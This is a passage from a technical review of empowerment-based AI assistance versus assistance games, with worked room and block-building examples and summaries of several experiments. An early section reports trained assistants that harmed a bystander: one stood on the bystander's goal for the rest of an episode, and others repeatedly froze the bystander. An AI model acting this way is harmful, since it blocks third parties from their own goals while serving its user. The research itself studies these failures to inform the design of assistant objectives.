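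Yang and colleagues measured empowerment as the information between a person's random first action and their position three steps later, with everyone moving at random after that. They said that an assistant disempowered the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
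|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any decrease counts under this definition, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. Most of the rates are close to that, given standard errors of around five percentage points. The clear exceptions are the two low rates for the empowerment objective and the 96% for goal inference. The decrease is measured relative to a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so in one layout the trained assistant "disempowered" the bystander by leaving a box where it was.

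In other layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander more actively. With the empowerment objective but not with goal inference, an assistant that could only push boxes, not pull them, moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that under goal inference, the bystander's movements were only interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved randomly, so the assistant had less reason to stop them.

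In another experiment, the assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The experiment used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before reaching their goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, it also significantly increased the bystander's reward, but it reduced the user's.

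Adding the two quantities with equal weight is a choice about whose influence matters. Heitzig and Potham criticize the channel-capacity approach for not addressing how to combine several people's empowerment, and they design their own objective to share power fairly across a population.

### Follow-ups in 2026

No independent replication of the ESR results appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest result comes from one layout in the bystander experiments, where an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment gave the user more reward than one that maximized the joint objective, which in turn gave more than one that acted at random. That experiment used simulated people and a different estimator.

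Other researchers have measured how empowerment relates to reward for agents acting alone. In a 2026 conference paper, Song and colleagues had language models play text versions of a block-filled grid and the Tower of Hanoi (moving disks between rods), browse websites, and use software tools. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with average reward. When the researchers added boxes to the grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi, both empowerment (relative to its maximum) and reward fell.

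This is evidence about ranking, which the ESR experiments lack, but much of the variation came from differences between agents, such as their language model, how much they remembered and whether they reasoned before acting. A more capable agent can both influence more and achieve more. An assistant, however, has to choose between situations for the same person. Adding boxes does change the situation, but it makes most goals harder at once, so it does not test cases where empowerment and reward rank situations differently, such as a choice between a few reliable options and many unreliable ones.

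Myers, Levine and Eysenbach, who worked on ESR and its coding successor, also contributed to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for larger environments. The method trains one policy to learn distinguishable skills, uses those skills to estimate potential empowerment, and trains a second policy to seek states where the estimate is high. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent learned to make tools and to build a house at night, when enemies appear, without being rewarded for either. The result shows that seeking empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a complex world, but the agent had no person to assist, so the experiment didn't test whether seeking empowerment serves another person's goals.

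Even there, the researchers had to choose which kinds of influence to count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's influence over its inventory, because an agent that sought control over its own health and hunger would also value the ability to make them worse. In another environment, where a four-legged robot could kick a ball, they compared counting influence over every joint and position with counting only influence over the ball.

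## Where empowerment-based help and assistance games part

We can learn little from the ESR experiments about how empowerment compares with reward inference done well. An assistance game defines what good inference should achieve. An assistant that solves the game sometimes takes the same action as one that maximizes empowerment and sometimes the opposite action, and we can work out which in small examples. We measure information in bits in this section.

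### The assistance game and its solution

The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the human observes θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes their shared expected discounted reward.

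Finding this pair is equivalent to a planning problem for a single decision maker who cannot observe θ. All the assistant needs to remember about the past is its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each value of θ. When the human takes an action a, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(human takes a | θ)

The assistant then picks the action with the highest expected reward under its belief. This expectation includes reward from future steps, so an action can be worth taking because the assistant will learn from what follows.

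Since both players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot their preferences. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and we can suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person with θ = 0.51 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that they liked paperclips and make 90 more, for a total reward of 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, which raises the total to 51. The person gives up 0.02 in reward from their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

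An empowerment objective scores all the robot's options equally here. The person's two items stay in the pile, so whatever the robot makes, you can tell from the final count which of their three actions the person took. Potential empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in every case.

### When both recommend the same action

Empowerment-based help and assistance games agree if all goals are equally likely, the assistant acts once with no evidence about the goal, and the human then acts alone and without noise. If every goal also takes equally long to reach, human reward and potential empowerment both rise with the number of reachable goals, as in the single choice without noise.

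The earlier examples dropped the equal-likelihood condition (the popular room) and the no-noise condition (the unreliable doors). Expected reward and empowerment can also disagree when the assistant has evidence about the goal. Suppose an assistant can unlock either rooms 1, 2 and 3 or room 4. With no evidence, unlocking the three rooms is better on both measures, giving an expected reward of 0.75 and empowerment of 1.58 bits, compared with 0.25 and 0 bits for room 4.

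Then the person points at room 4. If people point at the room they want 70% of the time and at each of the others 10% of the time, the assistant's probability that the person wants room 4 rises from 0.25 to 0.7. Unlocking room 4 has an expected reward of 0.7 and unlocking the other three has 0.3, so the assistance-game solution switches to room 4. The pointing doesn't change potential empowerment, so an assistant that maximizes it still unlocks the other three rooms, which the person probably doesn't want.

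### Carry the person or open the doors

The remaining conditions were that the human acts alone and that the assistant acts only once. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could carry the person, which would make them passive.

Suppose there are four rooms, the person wants to be in one of them, and γ = 0.9. The assistant can carry the person to the most likely room in one step, where they then stay. Or it can open all the doors so that the person can walk to the right room, which takes three steps in total. If the assistant assigns probability p to the most likely room, carrying has an expected reward of 0.9p, and opening the doors has an expected reward of 0.9³, or 0.729. Carrying is better when p exceeds 0.81.

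| Belief in likeliest room | Reward from carrying | Reward from opening doors | Potential empowerment, carrying | Potential empowerment, opening doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.729 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.729 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.729 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

After the person points at a room once, the belief is 0.70 and the assistant should open the doors. After they point at the same room again, the belief rises to 0.94 and the assistant should carry them there. An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment opens the doors in every row, even when it is certain of the goal, because a person who is carried ends up in the same room whatever they do.

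Effective empowerment gives nearly the same result. If the assistant's evidence counts as part of the state, the person's choice among the open doors conveys 0.41 bits at a belief of 0.94, compared with 0 bits if the assistant carries the person. Both values are zero only at complete certainty and with a person who never errs.

The threshold of 0.81 depends on what happens after a mistake. If the assistant could still open the doors after carrying the person to the wrong room, so that they arrived three steps later, it should carry them whenever its belief exceeds 0.30. The threshold also applies only if the person doesn't mind being carried. If they value arriving that way less than 81% as much as walking there, the assistant should open the doors even if it is certain of the room. The assistant in an assistance game can therefore favor independence, but only if it considers that the person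 might value independence.

Doing a task for someone does not always remove their influence. An assistant could wait for the person to point and then carry them wherever they pointed. The person could then select any of the four rooms, so potential empowerment would be 2 bits, as with open doors. But the person would have only one gesture, which is right 70% of the time, so the expected reward would be 0.9² × 0.7, or 0.57. Opening the doors is better for this person, but potential empowerment is the same either way because the person's errors don't reduce it.

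### Helping someone finish

Reaching a goal often means giving up alternatives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. In the earlier example, a family that decides to have a child goes from ten possible holiday destinations to three, which would lower their potential empowerment from 3.32 bits to 1.58. In an assistance game, the assistant treats the family's preparations as evidence that they want a child, and the lost destinations matter only as much as the family cares about them.

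Lunar Lander has the same conflict, since the empowerment bonus rewards hovering. Du and colleagues' copilot landed because its reward also included landing at the right site. The designers had therefore supplied the information about when to stop. In an assistance game, the assistant would infer that information or the reward function would include it.

The problem is smaller if only the person can end the task. In Ellis and colleagues' coding set-up, the programmer chooses when to finish, and the assistant can only suggest text. The assistant cannot keep the program unfinished to preserve the programmer's options, although it can still make poor suggestions.

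### Asking a question or waiting for evidence

An assistant in an assistance game asks a question if the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the reward lost by asking. In the four-room example, suppose a question takes one step and the person always answers correctly. Asking and then carrying the person earns a reward of 0.9², or 0.81, which is better than opening the doors. The assistant should carry the person without asking only if it already assigns a probability above 0.9 to the room they want.

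If the answers are less reliable, asking may not be worth the delay. With no other evidence and answers that are right 85% of the time, asking and then carrying has an expected reward of 0.69, slightly less than opening the doors at once, so the assistant should open them. Similarly, after one gesture, waiting a step for another has an expected reward of 0.71, which is also slightly less than opening the doors.

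Ellis and colleagues avoid clarifying questions because they interrupt people, and their assistant stops when it is uncertain. This is sensible if the next part takes the programmer little effort to write. But if a one-word answer would let the assistant write the next hundred lines correctly, stopping leaves the programmer to write lines the assistant could have written. In an assistance game, the assistant can weigh the interruption against the work an answer would save the programmer.

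An empowerment objective may also favour asking the person a question, because the person gains influence if their answer determines what happens. But the objective does not require the assistant to interpret the answer correctly. An assistant that consistently carried people to the room after the one they named would still give them 2 bits of empowerment.

### When inference blocks the true goal

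The case against reward inference is strongest when the assistant is confident and wrong. This can happen when the person's goal is not on the assistant's list, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a belief that starts at zero. Suppose the person wants to go to the garden, which is not on the list, and the garden gate is next to room 1. They point in that direction twice, the assistant's belief in room 1 reaches 0.94, and it carries them there. Their reward is 0, but it would have been 0.729 if the assistant had opened all the doors and the gate. Carrying is worse than opening everything when the chance that the goal is missing from the list exceeds about 14%. Missing goals also caused failures in Du and colleagues' block experiment.

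A wrong model of the person can be just as harmful. Suppose people actually point at the room they want only 40% of the time and at each of the others 20%, but the assistant still assumes 70% and 10%. After two matching gestures, it assigns a probability of 0.94 to having the right room, but the true probability is 0.57. Carrying the person then has an expected reward of 0.51, while opening the doors still has 0.729 because it doesn't depend on how the assistant interprets gestures.

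Inference can also fail when the list of goals is correct and the person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add one block, and then the robot will add another. The compact shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

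The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone, so it expects someone who wants the tall shape to be equally likely to start with either placement. If the robot's initial belief in the compact shape is p, seeing the person place a block at the side raises it to 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.25, the belief rises to 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever p is below 1/3, a person who wants the compact shape cannot get it, whatever they do. Having the robot assume a more rational person doesn't help, because both placements are equally good ways to start the tall shape.

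### One round of reasoning about each other

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person anticipates its response. Someone who wants the tall shape then has a reason to start on top, since the robot might misread a block at the side. A block at the side therefore identifies the compact shape, and the robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, whatever its initial belief.

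This single round of reasoning provably solves the whole assistance game under two conditions. The best actions for different goals must not overlap once the person takes the robot's response into account, and choosing an action that reveals the goal must not reduce the person's reward. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and each player's number of actions. The algorithm does not handle cases where one action is best for several goals.

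The authors call the resulting robot "maximally empowering" because the person can convey and achieve any goal. In this example, the method does increase potential empowerment from 0 bits to 1 bit. But maximizing potential empowerment would not be enough to find it. The robot has four possible rules for responding to the person's block. The table assumes that the person knows the rule, wants the compact shape with probability 0.25 and gets a reward of 1 for the right shape:

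| Response to side | Response to top | Possible results | Potential empowerment | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | side | tall | 0 bits | 0.75 |
| side | side | compact or tall | 1 bit | 1 |
| top | top | tall or tower | 1 bit | 0.75 |
| side | top | compact or tower | 1 bit | 0.25 |

Three of the rules give 1 bit, but two of those three offer a four-block tower that nobody wants. An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment has no reason to prefer the rule that serves both goals, and might choose one that serves the person much worse than the ordinary inference did.

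The one-round method depends on people signalling as the robot expects. If people who want the tall shape still start with either placement equally often, the robot builds the wrong shape for half of them, and overall success is 62.5%. The ordinary inference would succeed 75% of the time, because it always builds the more popular shape. The new method does better only if people who want the tall shape start on top more than two-thirds of the time. A person who notices the mistake can learn to start on top, but with the ordinary inference, someone who wanted the compact shape could not get it by changing their behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results numerically but did not test them with people.

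### What reward inference can now do

For years, assistance games could be solved only in tiny environments. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Even so, earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

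Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained assistants to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point whenever either does so incorrectly. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the rewards were too noisy for it to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time.

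AssistanceZero separates these tasks. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions before choosing one. With a simulated person and houses that were not in the training data, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
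|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| predicts what the person would build | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

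Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how best to model the person. Models that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions predicted real players badly and built much faster than they did. The best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded play. Good inference in this game thus required data on real behaviour, but recordings of 18 sessions with five people were enough.

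These results weaken the objection that reward inference cannot handle many goals. They do not show what happens when the goal is missing, because the test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses and the form of the reward was known. The researchers also did not test an empowerment-based assistant in the game.

Assistance games also have a recent guarantee on reward itself. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference and acts, the assistant responds to the action, and both observe the reward. The paper provides efficient learning methods for both players whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless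 the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts doubt.

This guarantee holds even if the human's preference changes from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on what the players do. But the human must follow the prescribed learning method, and the assistant must find out how much reward each round produced. Empowerment-based methods have neither requirement, but they lack a comparable guarantee for an assistant that works with a person over many steps.

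### Does an empowerment maximizer infer rewards anyway?

The two approaches may be less different than they seem, because an assistant that maximizes empowerment arguably has to infer rewards implicitly. To estimate how a person's actions affect the future, it must learn how people behave, and people's behaviour depends on their goals. If it remembers what someone has done so far, its predictions may therefore reflect that person's goal.

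This is plausible, but effective empowerment gives the assistant the wrong incentive once it can predict what the person wants. When the assistant doesn't know which of four rooms a person wants, their choice of door carries 2 bits of information. After the person gestures twice towards the same room, the choice carries only 0.41 bits, because the assistant can nearly predict it. The assistant would gain more by steering the person towards a less predictable choice than by helping them reach the room they probably want. In an assistance game, the same gestures make the assistant more willing to act on the likely goal.

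A second argument relies on a step in the proof of the 2024 theorem that replaces information about future states with information about the person's reward function. This step fails in the example of the two locking doors. If it were valid, maximizing effective empowerment would at least raise a lower bound on how much the person's actions reveal about their goal. But learning the goal would still not ensure that the person reaches it, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved with their example of swapped outcomes.

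The proof also suggests a third argument, that the assistant guides people towards states with high value. The entropy H of a Boltzmann-rational human's choice, in nats, satisfies

−H = β × (expected action value) − ln Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a))

A higher expected value does not by itself reduce the entropy or increase the information about the goal, because adding the same amount to every action value raises both terms on the right equally. A person choosing between rooms worth 1 and 0 behaves exactly like someone choosing between rooms worth 101 and 100. The formula therefore gives the assistant no reason to move the person from the first pair of rooms to the second.

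Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment takes the place of the human's reward function. This classification is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the assistant infers the person's goals. Once a known formula replaces the unknown reward, the assistant has nothing left to learn about what the person wants.

### Combining the two objectives

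Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. The simplest combination adds the two:

expected reward + c × potential empowerment

In the four-room example, a weight of c = 0.05 makes the assistant more cautious, raising its threshold for carrying the person from 0.81 to 0.92. If c is above about 0.086, the assistant ignores what it has learned and never carries them, even when it is certain. The right weight depends on how often the assistant's beliefs are wrong and on the units of reward.

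Heitzig and Potham propose a measure called individual power. In the four-room example with ζ = 2, it is 1.09 bits if the assistant opens the doors and −0.30 bits if it carries the person, so an assistant that maximizes individual power opens the doors even when it is certain of the person's goal. Weighting the goals by the assistant's belief would make the assistant respond to evidence. With ζ = 1, it would then carry the person once its belief in a goal exceeded 0.81, the same threshold as in the assistance-game solution. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the threshold would be 0.66. This is too low to maximize human reward, because squaring the discounted success rates penalizes delay twice.

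An assistance game can also produce a hybrid without a separate empowerment term if it allows for the person wanting something not on the list. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 for each of the four rooms and 0.2 for an unlisted goal. It assumes that someone with an unlisted goal points at each room equally often, and that opening everything would let them reach that goal in three steps. If the person points at room 1 twice, the probability that they want room 1 rises to 0.84, and the assistant carries them there. If they point at room 1 and then at room 2, the probability of an unlisted goal rises to 0.28, no room has a probability above 0.32, and the assistant opens everything.

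This assistant keeps the person's options open when it has reason to doubt its list of possible goals, and it stops doing so as evidence for one goal accumulates. It still needs to model how people with unlisted goals behave and to know which options might matter to them.
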